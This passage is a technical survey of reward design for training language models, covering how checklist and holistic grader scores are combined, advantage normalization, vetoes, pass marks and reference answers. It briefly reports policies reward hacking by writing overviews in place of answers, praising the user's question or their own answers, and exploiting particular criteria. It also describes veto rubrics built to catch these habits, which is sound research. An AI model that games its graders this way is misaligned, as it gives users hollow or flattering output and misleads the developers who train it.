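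The holistic score can also outweigh the checklist. If every note in a group meets the same four items, σ_C is zero and the holistic score has an effective weight of 100%, however small λ is. This makes it a useful tie-breaker, but a dangerous one if the remaining differences are noise, because dividing by the standard deviation restores them to full size. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a severe case in training AI agents, where the added reward was for prediction rather than overall quality. When all attempts in a group failed at the task, the added reward supplied nearly all of the spread. Changing its coefficient over a tenfold range made no consistent difference to the size of the advantages, and performance collapsed at every setting.

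Standardizing the checklist and holistic scores separately would make the effective weight equal to λ whenever both scores vary. *GDPO* (2026) recommends the same step for a different reason, that standardizing the sum loses distinctions. In a group of two, ordinary GRPO gives the better response +1 whether it leads on both scores or leads on one and ties on the other. Standardizing separately, with equal weights, gives it +2 in the first case and +1 in the second.

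The drawback of GDPO's method is that a holistic score with hardly any spread gets its full weight even when the spread is only grading noise. The benefit is also inconsistent. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained coding models of four sizes on seven rewards. Average accuracy with GDPO's method was within 0.2 points of ordinary GRPO for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest. Their own method did better than both at every size, but it changes only the denominator of the advantage, which affects how large an update each group produces. It would not give a holistic score with little spread any more influence relative to the checklist.

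### The universal requirement

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) contains an early example of an overall item in checklist training. In its method, Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback, a large model wrote checklists for 130,000 user instructions and gave each item an importance weight of up to 100. The model then graded two responses to each instruction from 0 to 100 on every item, with short programs helping on items that code could check. The response with the higher weighted average became the preferred one, and a smaller model learned from the pairs by direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other.

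In early experiments, the trained model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. For the condolence prompt, this might be a paragraph saying that the note will name the father, express sympathy, share a memory and offer help. A lenient grader could pass this on most items, even though it isn't a usable note. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added the same "universal requirement", weighted 100 out of 100, to every checklist. It asks whether the response addresses the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and whether its tone suits the context.

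The universal requirement has a weight of 100, the highest an item can have, but its share of the score depends on the other items' weights. One published checklist, for translating a sentence into Spanish, has two items of weight 100, so the universal requirement would make up a third of the total. Another, for a question about dyspraxia in the fire service, has five items whose weights add up to 420, so its share would be 19%. The method trains on pairs of responses, so the spread of scores within a group doesn't affect training. The item changes the training signal only when it changes which response in a pair scores higher, or which pairs pass a filter that keeps those with the largest difference on at least one item.

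The idea has a precedent in *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which trained a reward model that takes written principles as part of its input. The policy exploited this model in three ways: it gave general advice instead of a concrete solution, praised its own answer, and added unrequested lessons, such as further examples after solving a math problem. The researchers wrote a principle against each habit and added all three to the reward model's instructions, without needing to retrain it. They called this "markedly effective", but their account of the fix doesn't report how often the habits occurred before and after it.

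Viswanathan and colleagues did not isolate the effect of their item either. They compared two ways of writing checklists, varied the number of grading samples, and removed the programs or the model's grades, but never removed the universal requirement alone. They also trained on a single overall score from the same grader, with nearly the same prompt and no checklist. The model's average on IFEval, a test of explicit instructions such as length limits, fell from 77.3 to 75.2 with this training, while checklist training raised it to 78.6. General criteria evidently could not replace the checklist in that setting, but the experiments did not measure whether they improved the checklist or stopped the overviews.

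### Combining rubric, global and code scores

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the parts of their reward separately in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. The reward has up to three components, each between 0 and 1.

- The rubric score s_r is a weighted average over items that GPT-5 wrote from the prompt alone. A grader marks each item "yes", "part" or "no", worth 1, 0.5 or 0.
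- The global score s_g is a rating of the whole response from 0 to 10, divided by 10. The grader sees the prompt and the response but not the rubric.
- The code score s_c is the share of automatic checks that the response passes, for requirements such as word counts and forbidden phrases.

When a prompt has requirements that code can check, the reward is

R = (s_r + s_c + α s_g) / (2 + α)

and otherwise it is (s_r + α s_g) / (1 + α). With α at 1, λ is one third in the first case and one half in the second. The weight applies to the rubric score as a whole, so it doesn't fade as the rubric gets longer.

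Weng and colleagues first tested the reward as a grader on RewardBench 2, with α at 1 and the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B doing the grading.

| RewardBench 2 domain | Rubric | Global | Rubric and global | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 69.4 | 76.8 | 79.7 | 79.5 |
| Precise instructions | 54.4 | 61.8 | 68.3 | 71.0 |
| Math | 84.8 | 84.4 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| Safety | 84.1 | 90.5 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
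| Focus | 77.5 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.7 |
| Ties | 91.8 | 88.6 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| Overall | 77.0 | 80.0 | 84.7 | 85.1 |

Combining the rubric and global scores worked better than using either alone in every domain. With an older grader, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rubric score did better than the global score (72.2 to 66.3), but the combination was again the best, at 76.5. So the benefit doesn't depend on which score is stronger.

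Weng and colleagues attribute the gain to the two scores measuring different things: the rubric covers specific requirements, while the global score covers coherence, usefulness and how the parts work together. Part of the gain may come simply from combining two scores. Averaging two imperfect scores of the same response tends to improve accuracy because some of their errors cancel, and adding two coarse scores produces fewer ties than using either alone. An average of two separate global ratings might therefore also have beaten 80.0. The experiment didn't test this, so it supports using both scores but doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the holistic view.

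### Why the gain shrank in training

The same components then served as rewards for training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with the prompts, settings and budget held fixed. The trained models were tested on IFEval, on IFBench, a similar but harder test, and on WritingBench, where GPT-4.1 grades the writing.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
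| Before training | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
| Rubric and global | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| All three | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

Adding the global score to the rubric removed a third of the errors on RewardBench 2. In training, it added only 0.6 points to a gain of 6.9, and the differences on the individual tests are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The global score alone graded better than the rubric alone, but training with it led to worse writing, with a WritingBench score of 53.2 compared with 57.9 for the rubric. The code score, by contrast, added just 0.4 points on RewardBench 2 but 2.1 in training.

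The choice of tests explains some of this. IFEval and IFBench consist of instructions that a program can check, so they favor the code score and leave little for an overall judgment to improve. Weng and colleagues also tested the full reward on Arena-Hard and a creative-writing benchmark, where an overall judgment should matter more, but they did not compare the components there. The benefit for open-ended writing could be larger than 0.6 points.

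The grading task also changes between RewardBench 2 and training. On RewardBench 2, a serious fault in a wrong response can lower its overall rating. In training, the grader compares 16 responses from a single policy to the same prompt. These are more alike, so most of them may get the same overall rating if the scale is coarse.

A third cause is the reward's own design. During training, Weng and colleagues lowered the global score's weight steadily:

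α at step t = max(0, 1 − t/800)

Training lasted about 800 steps, so on prompts without code checks, λ began at one half, was one third at the midpoint, and ended at zero, averaging about 0.31 over the run. By the end, the policy was learning from the rubric alone, which may have erased some of what it had learned earlier from the global score.

The stated reason for the schedule is that responses to a prompt differ widely in overall quality at first and later become more alike, so the global score distinguishes them less well. But global scores already lose effective weight when they bunch together, so lowering α reduces their influence a second time. The schedule makes sense if the late differences in global scores are mostly noise. If they are real, the global score is most useful late in training, because the policy then meets most of the listed items and its responses differ mainly in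 what the list leaves out. The rubrics in this experiment were less likely than most to stop distinguishing responses, because the instructions for writing them ask for items that still separate good responses from each other.

Weng and colleagues did not try a constant weight or any other schedule, so their data can't settle the matter. Li and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that the best mixture changes during training. In *EvoRS*, a program revised the reward every five steps, including its criteria, its scoring methods and the way it combined them. A policy trained from the start with the final version of that reward scored lower than one trained with the changing version, with 60.6 against 65.7 in role-play and 56.3 against 57.0 in writing. The experiment did not vary the weight of an overall score separately from the other changes.

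Weng and colleagues also left out the division by the group's standard deviation and multiplied each response's difference from the mean by 6, so that small differences stay small. In a side experiment with the older grader, the policy improved faster this way and reached a higher peak. In a hybrid reward, the change limits how much small holistic differences are amplified when checklist scores tie. It doesn't restore the holistic score's influence when holistic scores bunch together but checklist scores still vary.

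### Double counting and the wording of the item

A grader who rates the condolence note as a whole will notice whether it names the father, expresses sympathy and offers help, which the checklist already counts. If these qualities also affect the overall rating, they get more weight than the designer intended, and the unlisted ones get less.

Suppose the holistic score is one quarter checklist score and three quarters U, a rating of everything the list omits. Substituting this into the formula gives

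final score = (1 − ¾λ) × checklist score + ¾λ × U

With λ at 2/7, only 21% of the score depends on the unlisted qualities, not 29%. The implied values of U are 0.93 for note A and 0.20 for note B. An item that covered only the unlisted qualities would separate the notes more sharply, so it would need a weight of about 1.4 instead of 2 to raise A's score to match B's.

Weng and colleagues describe their global score as covering "residual holistic quality", but they give the grader a broader task. They tell it to consider helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, and say it need not consider depth or detail. Many rubrics also list relevance or accuracy. To limit overlap within the rubric, Weng and colleagues banned vague items such as "overall high-quality response" and told the rubric writer to remove any criterion that another already contains. They did not apply that rule to overlap between the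 rubric and the global score.

The universal requirement overlaps even more. The dyspraxia checklist already has items on being concise and on avoiding irrelevant information, with a combined weight of 150, and the universal requirement covers much the same thing with a weight of 100. The grading prompt then repeats both of the universal requirement's criteria as general instructions for every item, though it also includes an instruction to focus on the question at hand. A rambling response could therefore lose points on the universal requirement, on the two similar items and, to some extent, on all the others, so the published weights don't show how much relevance really counts.

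Double counting can sometimes help, because a second measurement of the same quality can correct an error in the first. If the grader wrongly decides that Response A offers no specific memory of the father, an overall rating that reflects the memory makes up for part of the mistake. The formula of Shen and colleagues implies that this benefit is smaller when one grader supplies both scores and tends to make the same mistakes in each. A statistical method called whitening can remove the overlap, but it doesn't tell the grader what to look for.

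The wording of the item should depend on its purpose. A question about general quality works best as a second opinion. The grader can answer it without seeing the checklist, so the two scores are more independent and the answer is still useful when the checklist is badly written. λ should be fairly large, since much of the rating will overlap with the checklist score.

A question about what the list omits is better suited to a checklist that the designer already trusts. For the condolence note, it might read, "Apart from the five points above, does the note sound as if someone who knew this colleague wrote it?" A smaller weight is enough, and an author who gets a low score knows to look for a problem outside the listed points. But the grader has to see the list and then disregard it, and the halo effect may still bias the answer. Neither Weng and colleagues nor Viswanathan and colleagues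 compared this wording with a question about general quality.

Sun and colleagues took a narrower approach and wrote rules against specific faults they had seen. One such rule, against describing the note instead of writing it, is easy to grade and overlaps with almost no other item in the checklist. But these rules cover only faults that someone has already noticed, and a policy may develop others during training.

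## Letting an overall judgment replace or override the item sum

An overall-quality item still goes through the formula, so it can lower response B's score by at most λ, however poorly a grader rates the response as a whole. Other designs give the overall judgment more power. It can supply the entire score, change the item sum under stated conditions, or set the checklist score needed to pass.

### One score from the whole list

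In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole checklist with its weights and returns a single score. Gunjal and colleagues compared this with the usual method, which they call explicit aggregation, where the grader judges each criterion separately and a formula takes the weighted average of the verdicts. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, and had o3-mini or GPT-4o write 7 to 20 criteria for each one with a reference answer in view. They then used each method to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for 300 steps of GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. For implicit aggregation, the grader rated each response from 1 to 10, and they rescaled the rating to run from 0 to 1.

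The medical policies were tested on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice questions. Scores are percentages.

| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.2 | 30.3 |
| Overall rating without a rubric | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Item sum, generic criteria | 24.7 | 34.9 |
| Item sum, o3-mini's rubrics | 25.6 | 33.3 |
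| Item sum, GPT-4o's rubrics | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Implicit, o3-mini's rubrics | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| Implicit, GPT-4o's rubrics | 31.9 | 36.6 |

With either set of rubrics, training on the single score produced a better policy than training on the item sum. HealthBench adds up physicians' criteria item by item, so the test didn't favor overall impressions. The choice of rubric writer also mattered less under implicit aggregation, where switching from o3-mini to GPT-4o raised the HealthBench result by 0.9 points, compared with 4.2 under the item sum. An overall judgment may therefore partly make up for a weaker list. It still needs a list, because without one the overall rating did only about as well as the generic criteria on both tests.

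The size of the advantage is uncertain. On GPQA-Diamond it is 10 to 13 questions. The researchers repeated that test four times, and most policies' scores had a standard deviation of 2 to 5 points. The repeats used the same trained policies, so they don't measure how much scores would vary between training runs. The HealthBench figures have no measure of spread.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that training a model for medical use on an item sum made its answers less appropriate, and that scoring the same criteria together as one list recovered nearly 40% of the loss.

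### Why the single score may work better

Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the grader balances the criteria for each prompt better than fixed weights can. Their company, Scale AI, goes further and says that for complex tasks it is better to trust a capable grader's understanding than a simple formula.

A mismatch between the rubric-writing instructions and the scoring formula supports the narrower explanation. The instructions for medical rubrics define an essential criterion as a critical fact or safety check without which "the response is invalid", but the formula doesn't invalidate a response that misses one. The average medical rubric had 7.5 items, about 31% of them essential. With a typical mix of weights, a response that misses one essential item loses a little under a fifth of the score. A response that is invalid by the rubric's own definitions can therefore still score above 0.8,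 while a grader who reads the whole list can mark it much lower.

The weights themselves seem to have contributed little to this result. In separate HealthBench runs, all with implicit aggregation, the score was 37.2% with the full rubrics, 37.6% with rubrics without weights, and 35.6% with only the essential items. The grader may have inferred from the items' content that a missed diagnosis is worse than a missing reminder to rest, or it may have ignored the weights even when they were included.

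However, the experiment changed more than the way of combining item verdicts. Under explicit aggregation, the grader judged each item separately, while under implicit aggregation it saw the whole list with the response and could reward qualities that no item mentions. To isolate the effect of the combination method, a researcher could give a model only the item verdicts and weights and compare its overall score with the formula's. Gunjal and colleagues did not run that comparison.

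Their test of graders of different sizes used 3,027 health questions, each with an ideal answer that clinicians had vetted and a copy that o3 had deliberately made worse, for example by removing a warning. Models from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and o3-mini, rated both answers from 1 to 10, and a grader was counted as correct if it rated the ideal answer higher. Graders of every size did better with a rubric, and the smallest improved the most. But they gave a single overall rating both with and without the rubric. The result therefore supports giving a rubric to a grader that makes an overall judgment, but it also doesn't show whether that grader's rating is better than the item sum. Equal ratings counted as errors, so some of the gain may come from the rubric breaking ties.

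The pattern was less regular when graders of different sizes supplied the training reward. Policies trained with rubric-guided ratings outscored those trained with plain ratings for all four graders, but the advantage did not shrink steadily as the grader grew. It was 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter grader, 0.1 with a 14-billion one, 0.8 with a 32-billion one and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini.

### What the item verdicts would have shown

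In Gunjal and colleagues' prompt, the implicit grader returns only a number, so a developer can't tell whether a 6 out of 10 for response B reflects the note's stiffness or an overlooked offer of help. Asking for a written explanation would help, but it might not match what determined the score.

Asgari and colleagues show how item verdicts help a developer diagnose a grader. Their ten yes/no checks failed most of the answers that people had judged faithful. A single score would have shown only that the grader was strict, but the researchers could see from the stored verdicts which checks were responsible. A check against conclusions that go beyond what the source directly supports failed 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions, and a check against merging passages failed 15 to 17. Answering a question from several passages requires some of both, so these checks were wrong for the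 task.

Their method divides responsibility equally among the checks a response fails, so each of k failed checks gets 1/k. A check's shares from flawed responses add up to its credit for catching faults, and its shares from good responses add up to its blame for false alarms. The method needs only a pass or fail label from a person for each response. These totals matter when someone revises the rubric. Of 186 checks that models deleted while reviewing rubrics, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only two carried any blame for false alarms.

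A developer who stores the verdicts can also change the rule for combining them without regrading anything. Using the same verdicts, one model-written rubric passed 5.6% of correct security reports when every check had to pass and 69.4% when the researchers allowed one failure.

Holistic grading does not reliably correct for bad items either. Rewriting the ten faithfulness checks as a single paragraph made grading much more lenient, because the grader stopped failing good answers over one borderline inference. But twelve model-written checks for security reports passed 4.2% of correct reports both as a checklist and as a paragraph. Those checks required content that the task had never asked for, such as advice on fixing the problem. Because that content was plainly absent, the grader enforced the requirement in both formats.

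A developer who uses implicit aggregation for the reward can keep some of the evidence by also grading a sample of responses item by item. If the single scores stop tracking the item verdicts, someone can read the responses where the two differ most.

### Caps, vetoes, tie-breaks and adjustments

An explicit override keeps the item sum and adds a rule for changing it. The item verdicts and the override both stay on record. The table applies four such rules to the condolence notes. Note A has a checklist score of 0.80 and a holistic score of 0.9, while note B has a checklist score of 1.00 and a holistic score of 0.4.

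| Rule | A | B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item sum alone | 0.80 | 1.00 | B |
| Cap: a holistic score below 0.5 limits the total to 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | A |
| Veto: a note that reads like a form letter gets 0 | 0.80 | 0 | A |
| Tie-break: the holistic score decides between equal sums | 0.80 | 1.00 | B |
| Adjustment: the grader may move the sum by up to 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.85 | A |

A cap stops a response from making up for poor overall quality by meeting more items. Its weakness is the threshold. If the grader gives B a holistic score of 0.5 instead of 0.4, the cap no longer applies and B's total jumps from 0.70 to 1.00. Model graders often change their rating by a step when they grade the same response again, so notes near the threshold would get very different rewards by chance. A sliding cap avoids the jump:

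final score = min(checklist score, holistic score + 0.3)

B gets 0.70 at a holistic score of 0.4 and 0.80 at 0.5, and A keeps its 0.80.

The most cautious rule is to use the overall judgment only to break ties. This leaves A behind B, but it would put a warmer note that also meets all five items ahead of B. For a five-item checklist with equal weights, the previous section's holistic item acts only as a tie-break when λ is below 1/6, because unequal sums differ by at least 0.2 and even the largest possible gap in holistic scores is too small to outweigh that difference.

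A bounded adjustment lets the grader overrule the checklist only in close cases. With a limit of 0.15, two responses can change places if their sums differ by less than 0.30. With a limit of 0.10, A and B would tie at 0.90. The grader can also give a reason for each adjustment, and a person can dispute that reason as they could any checklist item.

### Vetoes in training

In training, developers have used vetoes more than the other rules, usually for narrow faults. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary rubric reward by verdicts of 0 or 1 on a set of items that guard against reward hacking, so one violation makes the whole reward zero. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the other criteria and for a correct final answer.

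Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* that their policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria in early training runs. They collected the responses with unusually high rewards, sorted the exploits into types, and wrote a separate rubric to detect them. For creative and empathetic tasks, this rubric checks whether a response praises the user's question in its opening sentence or praises itself, as in a closing note that calls the answer comprehensive. A response that does either gets zero, whatever its other merits.

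The grader follows almost mechanical instructions. It isolates the first sentence, checks whether it refers to the question and praises it, then scans the rest of the response for set patterns and copies out any match. "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" is allowed because it praises the subject, not the question. The ordinary criteria are far broader. One is a 1-to-5 rating of the response's "relational efficacy", meaning its ability to connect with the user. This reverses the usual hybrid, since the reward comes from broad judgments and a narrow check can cancel it.

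Huang and colleagues report that the filter prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train longer, but they don't compare final policies with and without it. Their finished model gained an average of 5.2 points across seven benchmarks, mostly of writing and emotional intelligence, but that figure reflects the whole method, including two stages of training and careful data selection.

A veto also changes the advantages of the other responses in a GRPO group. Suppose four notes have sums of 0.80, 0.80, 1.00 and 1.00. The standard deviation is 0.10, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If a veto sends one of the better-scoring notes to 0, the standard deviation rises to 0.38. The advantages become about +0.4 for the two notes at 0.80, +0.9 for the one at 1.00 and −1.7 for the vetoed note. This pushes the policy strongly away from the vetoed fault, but the gap between the other notes shrinks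 from 2 to about 0.5. The smaller gap does little harm if the policy soon abandons the fault. If the veto keeps firing, or fires by mistake, it outweighs the rest of the rubric. If it fires on every note in the group, the policy learns nothing from that group.

A veto triggered by mistake therefore does more harm than a wrong verdict on an ordinary item, which takes away only that item's share of the score. A question like "Does the note praise itself?" is safer as a veto than "Does it read like a form letter?", because two readers may disagree about the second.

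### Setting the pass mark from global ratings

In medical schools' practical examinations, students move between stations and perform a task at each, such as explaining a diagnosis to an actor. The examiner fills in a checklist and also gives a global rating of the performance. The school uses the global ratings to set the pass mark for all students, but they don't change any student's score.

The method is called borderline regression. The school plots each student's checklist score against the global rating, fits a straight line, and sets the pass mark at the checklist score the line predicts for a "borderline" rating.

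Suppose examiners assess five condolence notes, with global ratings from 1 (clear fail) through 2 (borderline) to 5 (excellent).

| Note | Global rating | Checklist score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.8 |

The best-fitting line is

checklist score = 0.24 + 0.12 × global rating

It gives a pass mark of 0.48 at a rating of 2, so a note must meet three of the five items, a 60% threshold that nobody had to set in advance. If the items had been harder, the scores and the pass mark would have fallen together, and about the same notes would have passed.

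Adding response B, which meets every item but is rated borderline by the examiners, flattens the line to 0.44 + 0.08 × global rating and raises the pass mark to 0.60. B scores 1.00, so it still passes easily. The method corrects for a checklist that is too hard or too easy for everyone, but it can't correct how the checklist ranks individual notes.

The global ratings account for 90% of the variance in checklist scores across the first five notes, but 24% when B is included. Schools treat a low figure as a warning sign that the checklist and the examiners are measuring different things.

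The same procedure could set a pass mark for a model grader, for instance when a developer wants to filter training data. Experts would give each response in a sample an overall rating, and the fitted line would give each grader its own pass mark, lower for stricter graders. In GRPO, the pass mark would matter only if the developer turned scores into a pass/fail reward.

### The case for letting judgment overrule the list

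Whether an override improves grading is part of an older dispute. Sadler, drawing on experience of university marking, argued for overall judgment because a published list includes only some of the criteria a practiced examiner might use, and an essay may succeed or fail on one left off the list. The criteria also overlap and affect one another, so an examiner can't judge each in isolation and expect the total to represent the work.

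As a result, the total sometimes differs from the examiner's overall judgment. An essay the examiner finds brilliant may do only moderately well on the listed criteria, while a dull one does well on all of them, as response B does. An examiner bound by the list must then either award a grade that seems wrong or quietly change the item scores until they add up to the grade that seems right. Sadler would have the examiner judge the whole work first and then explain the grade using whichever criteria mattered in that case.

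The risk that examiners will alter item scores is a good argument for an explicit override, which lets them score each item honestly and separately record that they disagree with the sum. But Sadler's case rests on an analysis of how grading goes wrong, not on measurements of whether grades become more accurate when examiners can overrule the criteria.

### The case for formulas

Psychologists have studied a similar question since 1954, when Paul Meehl compared clinical combination, in which an expert weighs information about a person to make a prediction, with mechanical combination, in which a formula makes the prediction. Meehl found that the formulas generally did at least as well, and hundreds of later comparisons have tested this finding.

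*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, covered predictions about human health and behavior. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In a later preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 136 studies and wrote that no more than 5% favored the clinician. Neither method, then, was clearly ahead in roughly half of the studies.

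The gap is wider in hiring and university admissions. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared how well each method predicted promotion, supervisors' ratings, success in training and students' grades. Holistic combination consistently lost a substantial part of the information's predictive value. For job performance, predictions by formula had a correlation of 0.44 with the outcome, compared with 0.28 for holistic predictions.

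Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study, "Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination", is the closest parallel to scoring with a rubric. Three pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. They rated nine features of each biopsy and then the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the same pathologists' feature ratings did predict survival, which suggests that they had noticed useful information but lost much of it when they combined the features themselves.

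Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that such formulas often predict better than experts even when the weights are equal, or random but with the right sign, rather than fitted to past outcomes. This matters for rubrics because their writers pick the weights by hand. Applying the weights the same way every time matters more than the weights themselves, and a person who sees the same file twice may reach different conclusions.

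Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg, anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. But in a 1989 review, Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that people who are free to overrule a formula see too many exceptions, and would usually do better to follow it every time.

### From predicting outcomes to judging texts

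These studies bear only indirectly on Sadler's argument. In most of them, the expert and the formula had much the same information, so the studies tested which combined it better. But a grader who reads a condolence note has information that the item sum lacks, such as whether the sentences fit together. If the list omits what makes B a poor note, adding up its five items consistently can't make up for the omission.

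Prediction studies and note grading also differ in how judgments are checked. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) opens with parole decisions in Pennsylvania. Researchers can find out, without asking the parole board, whether a released prisoner commits another crime. The quality of a note has no such independent record, and the usual test is whether readers prefer it. Readers' preferences are overall judgments too, which may give a holistic grader an advantage that an expert predicting survival doesn't have. Hiring is closer to grading notes, since some of the outcomes that Kuncel and colleagues used were supervisors' ratings, and holistic combination did worse there too.

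The finding about inconsistency should carry over best to model graders, because they are inconsistent too. Averaging several overall ratings of each response would reduce the inconsistency, but it would require more grading and would not remove a systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers.

Einhorn's division of labor also suits a rubric that omits something important. The grader can notice that B reads like a form letter and rate how much it does, and the formula can give that rating a fixed weight. This addresses Sadler's complaint about missing criteria without letting the grader reweigh everything else. It doesn't cover faults that nobody foresaw, so a general overall item or a bounded adjustment is still useful for those. Vetoes are best kept for broken legs, which are rare, decisive faults that a grader can identify with little room for opinion.

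The implicit graders in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment still did better than the formula, perhaps because they could see the whole response or because the formula gave essential items too little weight. A developer can test whether an override helps on a particular task by asking people to compare only the pairs of responses whose order it changes. If people agree with the item sum on most of these pairs, the grader is overriding it too often.

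## Grading against a reference answer

Under any scoring rule, a grader can misjudge a response because it lacks information about what a good one contains. A reference answer can supply that information. It shows only the top of the scale, unlike exemplars for each level. It also serves as a guide to quality, unlike a baseline response, which the graded response is meant to beat.

### Three ways to use a reference

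Two prompts illustrate the options. The first, from the medical questions that Gunjal and colleagues used for training, asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates that a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents, but recommends only about 150 at first because correcting too fast is risky. The second prompt is the condolence note. Suppose its reference answer includes a story about the father mending the office coffee machine and an offer to take over the colleague's Thursday calls.

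The grader can see the reference while scoring. A response that recommends all 780 milliequivalents is clearly unsafe when compared with the medical reference, though its arithmetic is correct. Response B looks stiff beside the reference note.

Alternatively, someone can use the reference to write the criteria beforehand, and the grader then sees only those criteria. The medical rubric gives the most weight to applying the right formula and to recommending about 150 milliequivalents over four hours, and less to explaining why the first dose is partial. For the note, the rubric writer has to separate what makes the reference good from what merely happens to be in it. "Recalls a particular moment with the father" is a fair criterion, but "mentions the coffee machine" is not.

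The third option is to reveal the reference only after a first, independent score. *ABGEN* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this procedure to evaluate ablation studies designed by language models. An ablation study removes one part of a method to find out what it contributes. In this benchmark, human experts first scored each design from 1 to 5 on importance, soundness and faithfulness to the research. They then saw the study from the original paper and could adjust their scores if they had overlooked something.

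This order is meant to protect reasonable designs that differ from the reference. A rater who had liked Response A's memory of the father would have little reason to mark it down for not being about a coffee machine, but one who had approved the dose of 780 milliequivalents would notice the danger and lower the score.

Four experts who scored the same 40 designs agreed well, with kappas of 0.71 to 0.78. No comparison group saw the reference from the start, so the effect of showing it later is unknown. Human experts wrote their own designs for 20 of the tasks, and these averaged 4.80, about the same as the references' 4.77, so the references were not the only good designs.

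Model graders saw the reference from the start and agreed poorly with the experts. GPT-4.1-mini's scores had a correlation of 0.19 with the experts' scores, and the best of 14 graders reached 0.31. Zhao and colleagues did not try withholding the reference from model graders until they had given a first score. That would take two calls, one to score the answer and one to revise the score with the reference, and a developer could keep both scores to see how much the reference changed the grade.

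### What references added on HealthBench

Gunjal and colleagues compared several of these options by training the same small policy with five rewards on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts. They tested each version on 1,000 other prompts. Three of the rewards used rubrics, all with implicit aggregation.

| Reward | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Direct rating, no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference | 31.7% |
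| Model-written rubrics, without references | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubrics, with references | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |

The reference answer added 7.8 points when shown to a grader without a rubric and 3.9 points when shown to the rubric writer.

The difference between 31.7% and 35.9% is harder to interpret, because the second policy was trained with a rubric as well as a reference, and rubrics added 8.1 points even without references. The experiment did not include a grader given both a reference and a rubric written without the reference, so it doesn't show whether a reference is more useful to the rubric writer or to the grader. HealthBench's item-by-item scoring may also favor policies trained on criteria over one trained on comparisons with a reference.

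The rubric writer's knowledge matters too. In related runs without references, GPT-4o's rubrics gave 34.2%, so a better writer made up for about half of what the references added. But rubrics from a model with only 7 billion parameters still gave 31.9%, so rubrics help even when the writer isn't very knowledgeable.

The model-written rubrics' 1.1-point lead over the human-written ones is too small to mean much, because the reward based on o3-mini's rubrics with references scored 35.9% in this experiment and what seems to be the same reward scored 37.2% in another.

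References also differ in how much they contribute to a rubric. One of the science questions asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene and requires an explanation with examples. Its reference answer is a single sentence that names ethanol. Only one of the rubric's seven items comes from that sentence. The others come from the question or the rubric writer's knowledge.

### Tasks with many good answers

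In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested grading with reference answers on tasks such as following instructions, summarizing and conversation. Eleven open models picked the better response in 1,385 pairs that people had already judged. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the graders, wrote most of the references.

| Instructions to the grader | Accuracy |
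|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no reference | 72.3% |
| Improved prompt, no reference | 73.7% |
| Grader's own answer as the reference | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o's answer, with little guidance on using it | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o's answer, pick the more similar response | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o's answer as a guide to accuracy and quality | 79.1% |

Part of the 6.8-point gain came from better wording in the prompt. Compared with the improved prompt, adding the reference raised accuracy by 5.4 points, and most of that gain depended on telling the grader how to use the reference. The results were similar when graders rated each response separately from 1 to 5, as they usually do with a rubric, with accuracy rising from 67.8% to 73.6%.

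Weaker graders benefited most from references. With the improved prompt, adding a reference raised Llama-3-8B's score from 72.3% to 77.5%. Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen2.5-14B fell by about a point. GPT-4o, using references it wrote itself, rose from 86.8% to 87.6%. References in this experiment therefore helped mainly by giving weaker graders access to a stronger model's knowledge. A developer whose grader is the strongest model available can expect less benefit from a model-written reference.

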